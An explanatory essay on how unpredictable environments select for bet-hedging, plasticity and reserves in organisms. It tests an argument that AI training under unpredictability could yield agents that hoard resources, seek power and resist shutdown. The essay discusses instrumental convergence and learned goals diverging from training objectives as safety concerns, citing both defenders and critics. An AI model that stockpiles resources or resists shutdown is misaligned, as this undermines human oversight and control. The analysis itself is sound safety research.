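# Bet-hedging, generalists and variability selection: what evolution under unpredictability shows about flexible and resource-reserving agents

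## The argument from unpredictable environments, and the terms it needs

Many organisms live in environments they cannot predict. The rains may fail one year and flood the ground the next, or a hard frost may arrive a month late. Evolutionary biologists describe several different outcomes of natural selection in such conditions, and people often call all of them "flexibility". Some anthropologists argue that unstable climates produced human intelligence by favoring ancestors who could cope with many habitats over those suited to one.

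The same ideas may apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train modern AI systems with an automatic procedure that adjusts a system's internal numbers, its parameters, over many trials until the system performs well. They often vary the trials so that a system cannot succeed by mastering one situation. If evolution in unpredictable environments favors flexible organisms, does it follow that AI systems trained under unpredictable conditions will keep their options open and hoard resources? The answer matters for safety because people could find it hard to control a system that stockpiled money or computing power, or that resisted shutdown to preserve its future options.

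### Selection, genotype and fitness

Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, they pass their characteristics on, and the variants multiply at different rates. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates them. For example, if thick-coated mammals leave more young over a run of cold winters, and the young inherit the instructions for thick coats, thick coats spread without any animal intending it. An animal's genotype is its set of inherited instructions, its phenotype is the body and behavior it develops, including its coat, and its fitness is the number of surviving offspring it leaves. A "strategy" in this literature is a pattern of growth or behavior that a genotype produces, so plants can have strategies too.

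Fitness can refer to one individual or to the average over all carriers of a genotype. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018) point out in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* that when the environment varies at random, the genotype's fitness, rather than the individual's, determines which strategies succeed over evolutionary time. Fitness can also be averaged in two ways. Arithmetic mean fitness is the ordinary average over possible conditions. Geometric mean fitness determines a lineage's long-run growth and is reduced more by swings in fitness from one generation to the next.

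### What "unpredictable" can mean

Young, Frankenhuis and Ellis argue in *Theory and measurement of environmental unpredictability* that the usual definitions of unpredictability in research on human development are too imprecise to put into statistical terms. The word covers at least four separate properties.

How much conditions vary is different from how predictable they are. The standard deviation of a temperature record measures how much temperature varies, but not whether the changes were predictable, because shuffling the days leaves it unchanged. Winter is very different from summer, for example, but the change is predictable because it happens every year.

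Another is how well cues foretell what is coming. A cue is any signal that an organism can observe and that carries information about present or future conditions, such as day length. Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, separated this property from the pattern of variation itself. They simulated populations of 5,000 individuals, each living for five time steps, whose insulation against heat and cold could evolve. Temperature followed the equation

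E = A · sin(2πt / LR) + B · ε

where t is time, L is the length of a life, R is the number of generations in one environmental cycle, and ε is a random disturbance. The constants A and B set the weight of the regular cycle and of chance. A further quantity, P, gave the correlation between the cue an individual received and the temperature it was about to meet. At P = 1 the cue was a perfect guide, and at P = 0 it was worthless.

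The simulated animals evolved to adjust their insulation to cues when temperature varied entirely at random but the cues predicted it perfectly. They did not evolve to do so when temperature followed a perfectly regular cycle but the cues were worthless. An outside observer with a calendar could have predicted the cycle, but the animals could not sense where in it they were. In the sense that matters for selection, variation is therefore unpredictable when the information available to the organism does not predict it, so unpredictability depends on the organism as well as on its environment.

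The quantity R in the equation describes how fast the environment changes relative to an organism's lifetime. A drying trend that lasts a century fits within two elephant lifetimes but spans well over a thousand generations of fruit flies. In the simulations, speed changed the outcome even where cues were equally poor. When conditions drifted slowly, new mutations could arise and spread, and the population's average insulation followed the temperature with a lag. Biologists call this genetic change over generations adaptive tracking, and it doesn't require any individual to be flexible. When conditions changed too fast for mutation to follow, fixed compromises or mixtures of types evolved. Later work still relies on timescale and predictability. *High Capacity for Physiological Plasticity Occurs at a Slow Rate in Ectotherms*, a study of animals whose body temperature depends on their surroundings,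 starts from both when it sets out which response should evolve.

Environmental grain, the property outsiders most easily miss, describes whether carriers of one genotype all meet the same conditions or a mixture of different ones. When a drought covers a whole valley, it affects every seed from the same plant, and the environment is coarse-grained. If some of the seeds land in damp hollows and others on dry banks, the environment is fine-grained, and some carriers lose while others gain. Organisms can alter the grain of their environment. Haaland and colleagues give the example of dispersal, which scatters offspring among more varied small-scale conditions.

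Selection may favor caution in a coarse-grained environment and risk-taking in a fine-grained one, even if both are equally uncertain for each individual. In the evolutionary simulations in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019), strategies that accept more variable payoffs evolved in fine-grained environments. Selection favors these strategies when large payoffs bring more than proportional gains in fitness, so long as the carriers of a genotype do not all lose at once.

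The word "grain" has a second use that causes confusion. *The problem of mediocre generalists* reviews the early models of varied environments by Richard Levins, who sorted variation into spatial and temporal as well as coarse and fine. Some later authors call an environment fine-grained if a single individual passes through several conditions in its life. *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, for instance, uses the term for simulated environments in which each individual meets ten conditions. This use concerns how fast conditions change, but what matters for bet-hedging is whether relatives do well or badly together.

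### Scarcity and harshness

Scarcity means there is little of something, though the supply can be steady, as with water in some deserts. Harshness has a more technical meaning in research on human development. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Nettle (2016), in *Cognition in harsh and unpredictable environments*, define it by the rates of death and illness from causes that an individual cannot control. They give two notions of unpredictability, both concerning variation in harshness. One is the range of possible outcomes around a given average level, and the other is shifts in the average itself across time and space.

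Harshness affects selection whether or not the dangers are regular. The shorter an organism's expected reproductive life, the more it gains by maturing and breeding early, even if it maintains its body less well. Where an environment is both harsh and unpredictable, Frankenhuis and colleagues argue that selection may favor a "present-orientation": vigilance, quick reactions, and a strong preference for immediate rewards. Such an organism uses its resources right away, so saving for an uncertain future is only one conceivable response to unpredictability.

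Much of the human evidence they review is observational, and they concede that impulsive people may end up in rough surroundings, rather than rough surroundings making people impulsive. Two findings come closer to isolating the effect of unpredictability. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds could have a treat at once or wait for a larger reward, and they waited less if the adult in charge had already been subtly unreliable. In other research, people who had grown up in unpredictable conditions were better at switching between tasks, but only after reading about economic uncertainty. A merely harsh childhood did not produce this advantage.

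### The responses

Biologists distinguish several ways a lineage can survive unpredictable conditions. Bet-hedging gives up some arithmetic mean fitness to reduce the variance in fitness, either because every carrier of a genotype takes the low-risk option or because one genotype produces different kinds of offspring. Plasticity, which includes learning, is the capacity of one genotype to develop or behave differently in response to cues. Generalism means doing tolerably in many conditions rather than very well in a few, as a specialist does. Reserves are stores that cover a shortfall. For example, small birds in winter carry more fat when temperatures are more variable or food is less certain, although the extra weight makes them less agile when escaping predators.

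Organisms can also change their surroundings. A well-insulated nest reduces temperature swings for the young inside it. On a larger scale, populations modify their habitat and so alter the conditions that later generations meet, which is usually called niche construction. *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020) discusses this process.

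### The argument in four premises

The inference from unpredictable environments to resource-hoarding AI runs through four steps:

1. Unpredictability selects for flexibility.
2. That flexibility includes keeping options open and holding reserves.
3. Training resembles natural selection in the relevant respects.
4. An agent that keeps options open and holds reserves will seek power.

If all four premises hold, training under unpredictability should tend to produce AI systems that seek power. The premises come from different literatures, and some have received much more explicit defense than others.

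Rick Potts, director of the Smithsonian Institution's Human Origins Program, is a prominent defender of Premise 1. His variability selection hypothesis holds that inconsistent conditions over long periods favored adaptability in human ancestors. In a 2016 Climate.gov interview, *Climate and human evolution*, Potts said that environmental variability "can also be an agent of natural selection". Nisioti and Moulin-Frier apply similar ideas to reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to earn more. They suggest that experimenters tune the rate of environmental change so that it is fast enough across generations to call for adaptability but leaves enough regularity for innate behavior to be useful. They aimed to build agents with a wider range of skills, and they draw no conclusion about hoarding.

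Premise 2 is the one writers most often leave unstated. It is easy to slide from "flexible" to "keeps its options open" because the phrases are close in meaning in ordinary English. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, argue explicitly for part of the premise. They observe that sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all widen the range of things the owner can do. They propose a general measure, "empowerment", which is the maximum amount of information an agent could send from its actuators (its muscles or motors) through the environment to its own sensors. An agent has no empowerment if its actions make no difference that it can sense. They hypothesize that the pursuit of empowerment guides the evolution of sensing and movement, and they tested the idea in scenarios such as balancing a pole on a cart. But their measure also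 applies in predictable worlds, so it does not by itself connect options to unpredictability. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, make that connection for agents that plan, with the example of a traveler who carries taxi money in case the bus breaks down.

Premise 3 has two versions, and researchers do not always distinguish them. In the first, selection acts on whole AI systems, which compete for users and developers. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, and argues that different systems will propagate at different rates. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* draws on that work and applies Lewontin's conditions to the market, where many developers build systems with varying features and competition determines which features become common.

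The second version concerns what happens during training. The standard procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the direction of change in the parameters that would most reduce the system's error and takes a small step that way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this the most salient selection pressure in the making of today's most powerful systems. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes it as cumulative selection on the parameters, but reports the objection that mutations in nature arise regardless of whether they would help, whereas each step of gradient descent already points toward improvement. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that evolution selected for reproduction and produced human brains that pursue other aims, and that training might likewise produce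 a system whose goals differ from the measure that shaped it. They offer this as an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. The premise therefore depends heavily on the words "in the relevant respects", which people usually leave out when they invoke evolution to talk about AI.

Premise 4 has by far the most defenders, under the name of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means because those means serve almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a standard formulation in 2012, and Joe Carlsmith built a longer argument for existential risk on it. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such means to fuel, which almost all drivers stop for, whatever their destination. Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend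 To Seek Power* (2021) gives a mathematical version, proving that in environments with certain symmetries, the best course of action under most reward functions keeps a range of options available. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists resources and open options among the proposed common means, and says that many, if not all, of these means count as power-seeking.

The premise also has critics. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that even if power would be useful to an agent, the agent may not pursue it, let alone pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Levinstein and Rushing distinguish being well placed to reach one's own goal from controlling the resources that people depend on. Most of this dispute is about what would serve an agent's goals, with little discussion of the agent's history, including whether it developed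 in a stable or unstable environment.

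## Bet-hedging: why a lower average can win

According to Premise 1, unpredictability selects for flexibility. Bet-hedging has the most fully developed mathematics of the responses that people call flexible. Because lineages grow by multiplication, natural selection can favor a genotype whose carriers leave fewer offspring, on average, than their competitors.

### Why fitness multiplies

Suppose that ten plants share a genotype. Carriers leave R₁ surviving offspring each, on average, in the first generation, R₂ in the second, and so on. If every offspring inherits the genotype, the number of carriers after n generations is

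N = 10 × R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

A steady growth rate G would lead to the same number if Gⁿ equaled the product of all the Rs, so G is the nth root of that product, which is the geometric mean. A genotype that doubles one year and halves the next returns to its starting number every second year, so its geometric mean fitness is 1. Its arithmetic mean fitness is 1.25, which would wrongly imply growth of 25 percent a year.

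*Evolutionary bet-hedging reconsidered* (Yasui, 2022) explains when each average applies. The arithmetic mean is correct within a generation, because the offspring of different mothers add up. Across generations, growth rates multiply, because the size of each generation depends on how many survived from the one before, so the geometric mean is correct. A single generation without survivors makes the product zero, however well the genotype did in the others.

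### Wet years and dry years

In *Bet-hedging*, Starrfelt and Kokko (2012) work through an example that Jon Seger and Jane Brockmann published in 1987. Each year is wet or dry with equal probability, and the whole population experiences the same weather. Four genotypes of an annual plant compete, and none can detect which kind of year is coming. One specializes in dry years and one in wet years. A generalist does equally well in both. The fourth, a diversifier, produces dry-year plants with probability 0.44 and wet-year plants with probability 0.56, whatever the weather.

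| Genotype | Fitness in a dry year | Fitness in a wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Diversifier | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The units are arbitrary. If 1 stands for 100 seeds, a dry specialist leaves 100 seeds in a dry year and 58 in a wet one. The diversifier's figures are averages over its mixture, which come to 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.6 = 0.776 in a dry year and 0.44 × 0.58 + 0.56 × 1 = 0.815 in a wet year.

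The wet specialist has the highest arithmetic mean and the generalist has the lowest. But over one dry year and one wet year, the wet specialist multiplies by 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, the generalist by 0.785 × 0.785 = 0.616, and the diversifier by 0.776 × 0.815 = 0.633. If all three start with equal numbers, these small differences compound so that after 100 generations, half of them dry, the generalist has nearly 4 times as many descendants as the wet specialist, and the diversifier has about 14 times as many.

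Real weather would not divide so evenly. If each year's weather is like a coin toss, the wet specialist is still ahead of the generalist after 100 years in about 31 percent of possible histories, those with 47 dry years or fewer. After 1,000 years it is ahead in only about 5 percent. Yet the wet specialist's average number of descendants over all possible histories is more than 6 times the generalist's after 100 years, because a small number of histories with unusually many wet years produce enormous populations. The arithmetic mean correctly predicts this average, but most lineages do not get that many wet years.

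### Individual variance and shared fate

The cost of variability has a simple approximate formula. Taking logarithms turns the product of fitnesses into a sum, so ln G is the average of ln R over the generations. The logarithm curve flattens as it rises, which means that a bad year lowers ln R by more than an equally large deviation upward raises it. For moderate deviations, expanding the logarithm gives

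G ≈ μ − V / (2μ)

where μ is the arithmetic mean and V is the variance of the genotype's fitness from generation to generation. The wet specialist's fitness is always 0.2 above or below its mean of 0.8, so V is 0.04. The penalty is 0.04 / 1.6 = 0.025, and G comes to 0.775, as in the table.

Starrfelt and Kokko then split V into two parts:

V = ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance in fitness that a single individual faces, and ρ is the correlation between the fitnesses of two randomly chosen carriers in the same year. A genotype's variance therefore falls if each carrier's success is steadier or if its carriers succeed and fail at different times. Conservative bet-hedging lowers σ², as in the generalist, whose carriers do equally well every year, while diversifying bet-hedging lowers ρ. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson-Matasci, 2008) describes these as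 two ways of being a generalist, the first at the individual level and the second at the genotype level.

Diversifying lowers the genotype's variance without lowering the risk to each plant. An individual diversifier plant is still a specialist of one kind or the other, and it does badly in the wrong kind of year. Its variance is about 0.042, slightly more than the 0.040 for a wet specialist. But the genotype's variance nearly vanishes, because the correlation between two diversifier plants is only about 0.01, compared with 1 for two wet specialists.

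Many bet-hedgers reduce both the variance in each individual's success and the correlation between individuals, as the diversifier does compared with the dry specialist. Starrfelt and Kokko treat conservative and diversifying bet-hedging as two ends of a continuum. Insurance is separate from bet-hedging because its safety margin raises an individual's average success instead of lowering it.

### When relatives do not share a fate

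Starrfelt and Kokko show why spreading eggs among several nests is often not a mother's best strategy, even if spreading risk is good for a lineage. Suppose a mother lays two eggs and each nest floods with probability one half, independently of the others. With both eggs in one nest, she has either no surviving young or two. With the eggs in separate nests, she has none, one or two, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The average is one survivor in both cases, but separate nests halve the variance.

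In a large population this hardly matters. Floods destroy some mothers' single nests and spare others', so the average over thousands of mothers is almost the same every year. The correlation ρ is already close to zero, so the average has almost no variation for a low-variance strategy to reduce. John Gillespie showed that when fates are independent, selection favors the genotype with the higher μ − σ²/N, where N is the population size. In a population of 1,000, using two nests benefits a mother as much as 0.0005 extra offspring would. If building the second nest reduces her average number of offspring by more than that, selection favors the single nest.

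The benefit of hedging therefore depends on environmental grain. In the fully coarse-grained version of the rainfall example, the best share of dry-year plants is 0.44. Starrfelt and Kokko also consider a landscape where a quarter of the ground is dry in some years and three quarters in others. There, the correlation among wet specialists falls from 1 to 0.25, and the best share of dry-year plants drops to 0.298. If half the ground were dry every year, the best share would be zero. The wet specialist would then win because of its higher arithmetic mean, even though each seed's landing place would be just as uncertain.

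Different forms of hedging can therefore replace one another. A lineage whose seeds already scatter over wet and dry ground has less to gain from also producing mixed types. Scattering may itself be bet-hedging, if the seeds lost on the way lower the lineage's average.

The simulations in *Bet-hedging as a complex interaction among developmental instability, environmental heterogeneity, dispersal* conflict with part of this account. Variation in space and variation in time selected for similar amounts of random variation in development, and the two together selected for much more than either alone. Starrfelt and Kokko's result depends on all individuals competing for places in one common population. They note that competition within patches would change the calculation, which may explain some of the disagreement.

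### How much unpredictability it takes

Even when a whole population shares the same weather, unpredictability favors diversity only above a threshold. Montgomery Slatkin and Russell Lande, and later James Bull, found this threshold for traits that vary continuously, such as the date a seedling emerges.

Suppose that there is a best date each year and that fitness falls off on either side of it along a bell curve whose width (its standard deviation) is ω. The best date shifts unpredictably from year to year with variance D. A genotype's seedlings emerge around the long-run average of the best date, with variance v among siblings. The long-run growth of the lineage is then

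ln G = constant − ½ ln(ω² + v) − D / [2(ω² + v)]

Greater diversity makes the middle term worse, because more seedlings miss the date that is best in a typical year. It improves the last term, because some seedlings are better placed in an unusual year. Growth is highest at v = D − ω². If D is smaller than ω², that value is negative, which a variance can't be, so a genotype does best with no diversity.

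For example, if ω is 10 days, ω² is 100. If the best date has a standard deviation of 8 days, D is 64, which is less than ω², so a genotype whose seedlings all emerge together wins. If the standard deviation is 15 days, D is 225, and the best variance among siblings is 125, a standard deviation of about 11 days. *Bet-hedging as a complex interaction among developmental instability, environmental heterogeneity, dispersal* confirmed in simulations that such a threshold exists.

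An organism that tolerates a wide range of conditions may therefore gain nothing by diversifying, even in a climate that looks erratic to an observer. More unpredictability may not lead to more hedging until it passes the threshold, which complicates comparisons between species.

### The gambler's version

The same mathematics applies to investors and gamblers who reinvest what they win. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how much of a bankroll to stake on a favorable bet. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and a bookmaker pays even odds, staking everything on heads each round gives the highest expected wealth, but the first tails leaves the gambler with nothing. Kelly's rule is to maximize the average logarithm of wealth, which for this coin means staking 20 percent of the bankroll each round. The bankroll then grows by about 2 percent a round in the long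 run.

A diversifying genotype divides its offspring among possible futures much as a Kelly gambler divides a bankroll among possible outcomes. If plants of the wrong type always died, the best share of dry-year plants would equal the probability of a dry year, regardless of how many seeds the successful plants produced. In the rainfall example, the wrong type still has a fitness of about 0.6, so a mismatch does less harm and the best mixture is weighted toward the slightly more productive wet-year type.

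Kelly's rule depends on compounding. If a gambler gets the same new stake each round and the winnings add up, the best strategy is to maximize the ordinary average. Expected return in reinforcement learning works the same way.

### Small populations

The geometric mean predicts the winner exactly only if the population is infinitely large. In a small population, a run of bad years can kill every carrier of a genotype before its long-run growth makes any difference.

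Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, simulated this conflict. The simulated environment switched at random between favorable and harsh conditions. A fast type reproduced at a rate of 1.0 in favorable conditions and died at the same rate in harsh ones. A slow type reproduced at 0.2 and died at 0.1. Each individual inherited a probability of producing fast offspring, which occasionally mutated. The population could not exceed a fixed size.

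Producing about 80 percent fast offspring gave the highest growth rate, while producing almost none gave the lowest risk of extinction. Populations limited to 100 individuals evolved a mixture between the two. Larger populations moved toward the fastest-growing mixture and smaller ones toward the safer mixture, because a large population can outlast most harsh spells. If both shrink at the same steady rate, a population of 10,000 takes about twice as long to disappear as a population of 100, and harsh spells of that length are much rarer. The pattern held for a second set of birth and death rates, in which each type did well in only one of the environments, but populations had to be much larger to approach the fastest-growing mixture.

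Hedging can also fail because its benefits come too late. A hedger reproduces less in ordinary years and benefits only when conditions turn. *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging* (Libby and Ratcliff, 2019) argues that selection over shorter periods limits strategies whose benefits come much later. A genotype that would win over a thousand years can still disappear during a long run of ordinary years.

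### What counts as bet-hedging

Starrfelt and Kokko use the strict definition, under which a strategy is bet-hedging only if it lowers arithmetic mean fitness. In their example, female frogs that spawned in several nests with different males had more surviving offspring on average. Ordinary selection for a higher average is enough to explain this behavior, even though it looks like bet-hedging.

Yasui considers the strict definition too narrow for field research. He compares one genotype with fitnesses of 10, 15 and 1 in three generations with another that has 9, 9 and 7. The steadier genotype has a lower arithmetic mean (8.3 against 8.7) and a higher geometric mean (8.3 against 5.3), so it counts as bet-hedging under the strict definition. If its last figure were 9 instead of 7, both its means would be higher than the other genotype's and it would no longer count, despite being even steadier.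 Yasui argues that hedging can lower a genotype's arithmetic mean fitness, but that researchers may not observe this in actual animals, for instance when the hedgers happen to live in better conditions. He would define bet-hedging as any strategy that raises geometric mean fitness and so helps a genotype avoid extinction in an unpredictable environment.

This looser definition makes bet-hedging much more common, and Yasui suggests that it would become a universal law of biology. But the definition also covers cases where nothing is given up, and it no longer separates hedging from simply being better adapted. Yasui also disagrees with Starrfelt and Kokko about fine-grained environments. They say that a hedger has little to gain there because fates are independent, while Yasui says that such environments promote bet-hedging because even specialists achieve a high geometric mean. *The foundations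 of bet hedging* (2024) finds problems with both definitions and proposes a richer classification of responses to unpredictable variation.

The strict definition is more informative for the argument about flexible agents because it covers only cases where selection favors a type that does worse on average. Ordinary selection for good performance would not produce these cases.

### The evidence

To show that bet-hedging occurs in nature, a researcher has to identify a trait that might spread risk, show that conditions vary unpredictably, and test whether the trait raises long-term fitness while lowering average fitness in the short term. In 2011 the biologist Andrew Simons sorted the published studies into six grades of evidence. Studies in the lowest grade only identify a candidate trait, while those in the highest show that the amount of hedging matches the amount of fluctuation in selection.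 According to Yasui, only 12 of the 103 studies provided strong evidence.

#### Desert seeds

Delayed germination in desert annuals is the classic case. In 1966 Dan Cohen modeled a plant whose seeds either germinate or stay dormant in the soil. Suppose four years in five are good. Each germinating seed yields 10 new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed has a 90 percent chance of surviving to the next year. If all the seeds germinate, the arithmetic mean is 8 seeds per seed, but the lineage ends in the first bad year. Long-run growth is highest when about 78 percent germinate, which lowers the arithmetic mean to 6.4 but raises the geometric mean from zero to 3.8.

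Cohen's model predicts that plants facing riskier conditions should keep more of their seeds dormant. Lawrence Venable tested this with more than two decades of records on annual plants in the Sonoran Desert and found that the species whose reproductive success varied most from year to year had the lowest germination fractions. Jennifer Gremer and Venable later produced some of the strongest evidence for bet-hedging by calculating the best germination fraction for 12 of these species. Their predictions matched the observed fractions well only when the models included crowding among plants.

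The result does not hold for every annual plant. In *Bet hedging is not sufficient to explain intraspecific variation in germination patterns*, Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2022) followed 20 populations of a Californian wildflower, *Clarkia xantiana*, for 15 years. Delayed germination increased long-term fitness in only 7 of them. The germination fractions their model predicted as optimal were two to five times higher than those observed, and populations facing more risk did not keep more seeds dormant. Some of the mismatch may come from the model, which left out crowding, as did the kind that failed for the Sonoran species. But crowding would not obviously explain why dormancy was unrelated to risk.

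#### Experiments that let hedging evolve

Field studies compare organisms that already differ. A laboratory experiment can begin with a population that does not hedge and see whether hedging appears.

*The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) reviews such an experiment with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The researchers grew 12 lines of the bacterium, alternating them between still and shaken flasks every three days. At each transfer they discarded every colony that looked like the round's founding type, then started the next round with one colony of the most common new type. In two of the lines, a type that switched at random between two forms appeared at the ninth round. One form had a thick capsule around the cell and the other mostly lacked it, and a colony of either form gave rise to both.

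A single mutation was enough to cause the switching, even when the researchers put it into the original strain. The mutation was in a gene that cells use to make some of the building blocks of DNA and proteins. But its spread depended on earlier mutations, which had left its immediate ancestor, the strain it had to compete against, less fit than the original strain.

The experiment proves that selection can quickly produce random switching from scratch. It is weaker evidence about unpredictability in general, because the flasks alternated on a fixed schedule and the experimenters' rule rewarded any lineage that could produce something new. Rainey and colleagues compare the rule to an immune system that recognizes and destroys whatever form of a microbe has become common. Later simulations supported the idea that novelty itself was rewarded, since types that produced new forms could win even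 when those forms were poorly suited to their surroundings. When another group put *Salmonella* through seven rounds of alternating selection without such a rule, no new switching type evolved, though seven rounds may have been too few.

*Ecological genomics of adaptation to unpredictability in experimental rotifer populations* (Tarazona, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) reports a more direct test of unpredictability. Rotifers are tiny aquatic animals that can reproduce without sex while a pond is full. When they reproduce sexually, they make tough eggs that lie dormant through dry periods. The researchers founded six identical populations from 270 wild clones and let the growing season vary predictably in three and unpredictably in the other three. Within seven cycles, the populations with unpredictable seasons began sexual reproduction earlier, and a smaller fraction of their dormant eggs hatched.

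Both changes fit bet-hedging. Early sex produces some dormant eggs in case the pond dries up soon, but it slows growth. Incomplete hatching keeps some eggs dormant in case the season is too short. At three sites in the genome, one variant also became universal or nearly so in all three populations kept in unpredictable conditions, but not in those kept in predictable ones. However, there were few populations, and Tarazona and colleagues caution that they tested only one pattern of fluctuation, so they cannot attribute the response to unpredictability itself.

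#### Comparisons and mechanisms

If unpredictability drives the evolution of hedging, species from less predictable places should hedge more. Rowiński, Sowersby and colleagues (2021), in *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability*, tested this in seven species of killifish, which live in pools that dry out every year and survive as eggs buried in the mud. Killifish seemed likely to show the pattern because a single batch of eggs may contain some that develop directly and others that pause for months. The researchers kept eggs at three temperatures and recorded how long each took to develop visible eyes. This time varied much more in some species than in others, but the differences were not clearly related to how much rainfall varied between years in the species' native ranges.

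The result calls for caution because the study compared only seven species, and only 614 of the 2,567 eggs survived long enough to count. Because of the threshold for continuous traits, hedging also need not rise steadily with unpredictability. Still, the study tested one of the theory's predictions in animals that seemed likely to confirm it, and found no support.

Krams, Krama and colleagues (2021), in *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, gave fruit flies repeated choices between a lit and an unlit passage. As expected under bet-hedging, flies descended from wild ones in Finland differed more from one another in their preference for light than flies from Kenya, where the climate is more stable. Feeding the Finnish flies a chemical that the body turns into serotonin reduced these differences, which suggests a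 possible mechanism. But Finland and Kenya differ in many ways besides the predictability of their climates, and the researchers did not measure whether variable preferences improved long-term fitness.

Studies of single-celled organisms often show the trade-off more clearly than they show why it evolved. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Bet hedging in a unicellular microalga* that genetically identical cells of the alga *Haematococcus pluvialis* divided into swimming and non-swimming types even without stress. After 11 days, a culture that started with only swimmers had nearly eight times as many cells as one that started with only non-swimmers. In very salty water, however, 48 percent of the non-swimmers survived, compared with 10 percent of the swimmers, and mixed cultures fell in between. The mixture spreads risk, but the experiment doesn't establish whether past unpredictability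 caused the alga to evolve it.

Conservative bet-hedging is harder still to establish, because playing safe can have other advantages. profmcinerney's *How Animals Play the Odds* gives the example of great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford. In 1987 Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins reported that these birds laid fewer eggs than the number that would give the highest arithmetic mean reproductive success, as a bet-hedger should. Other researchers have heavily criticized this interpretation. A smaller clutch may also leave the mother in better condition to breed again, which could raise her average success over her lifetime.

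There is good evidence that bet-hedging exists, including detailed quantitative evidence from the Sonoran annuals. The evidence that more unpredictability generally produces more hedging is much weaker. That prediction failed in *Clarkia* and killifish, as would be expected if the outcome also depends on crowding, how widely offspring scatter and how much variation an organism can already tolerate.

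### The seed that waits

A desert plant might have a genotype that leaves about a fifth of its seeds dormant each year. One of those seeds lies in the soil through a season of good rain while its siblings sprout, flower and set seed. The next year's seedlings all die in a drought, but the genotype survives in the dormant seed. It looks as if the seed gave up an immediate gain to keep a future option open.

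In Cohen's model, however, the seed has no information about either year. The genotype sets the proportion of seeds that sprout, and past selection has adjusted that proportion because lineages with other proportions died out or fell behind. Chance determines which seeds sprout, and the seedlings that died in the drought had the same genotype as the seed that survived it. Real desert seeds may also respond to the amount of rain, but that response is plasticity, and the hedge would work without it. Dormancy is not especially good for the individual seed, since many dormant seeds rot or are eaten before they sprout, and a seed that misses a good year may never get another.

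## Plasticity and learning: flexibility that depends on cues

A desert seed that stays dormant by chance uses no information. Many other organisms can sense something about the conditions they will soon face, and acting on that information can serve them better than hedging.

The water flea *Daphnia cucullata*, a crustacean about a millimeter long, grows a tall helmet if predators share its lake. The cue is a set of chemicals that the predators release into the water. Botero and colleagues cite the helmet as an example of irreversible plasticity, because it takes substantial resources to grow and lasts for life.

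Biologists describe plasticity with a reaction norm, a graph of a genotype's phenotype against its environment. For a plastic water flea, the graph of helmet length against predator chemical slopes upward, while for a bet-hedger it would be flat. A conservative bet-hedger might give every offspring a medium helmet, and a diversifying one might give 30 percent of its offspring a full helmet, but neither would adjust its offspring's helmets when the chemical appeared.

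A researcher can test for plasticity by raising genetically identical animals with and without the chemical. Bet-hedging is harder to establish. If genetically identical animals in the same water grow different helmets, the cause could be a built-in random process or a cue that the researcher overlooked. Joschinski and Bonte note in *Trans-generational plasticity and bet-hedging* that a claim of bet-hedging needs evidence that the trait does not follow the environment, and that this evidence is very difficult to provide.

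### Which response evolves where

Botero and colleagues let the different responses compete in their insulation simulations. Each animal had seven genes. One turned plasticity on or off, and another determined whether a plastic animal could readjust after it had developed. Two genes set its basic insulation and how strongly that insulation depended on the cue. Two more held an alternative version of those instructions, and the last gene set how often offspring used each version, so one genotype could produce offspring that followed different instructions.

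A perfectly matched animal scored 1. Developing as a plastic animal lowered its score by 0.02, and each later adjustment lowered it by another 0.01. For each combination of predictability (P) and number of generations per temperature cycle (R), the researchers simulated 100 populations for 50,000 generations. Temperature followed a regular cycle in these runs, so all the unpredictability came from poor cues.

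At most combinations, nearly all the populations evolved the same response:

| Quality of cues | Length of the temperature cycle | Response that evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Short, with large changes within a lifetime | Reversible plasticity |
| Good | Longer, with little change within a lifetime | Irreversible plasticity |
| Poor | About one generation | Conservative bet-hedging |
| Poor | About three generations | Diversifying bet-hedging |
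| Poor | About 1,000 generations | Adaptive tracking |

If the temperature swings within one lifetime, an animal that sets its insulation only at birth soon has the wrong amount, so the benefits of readjusting outweigh the drawbacks. If the cycle is longer, the amount set at birth stays roughly right.

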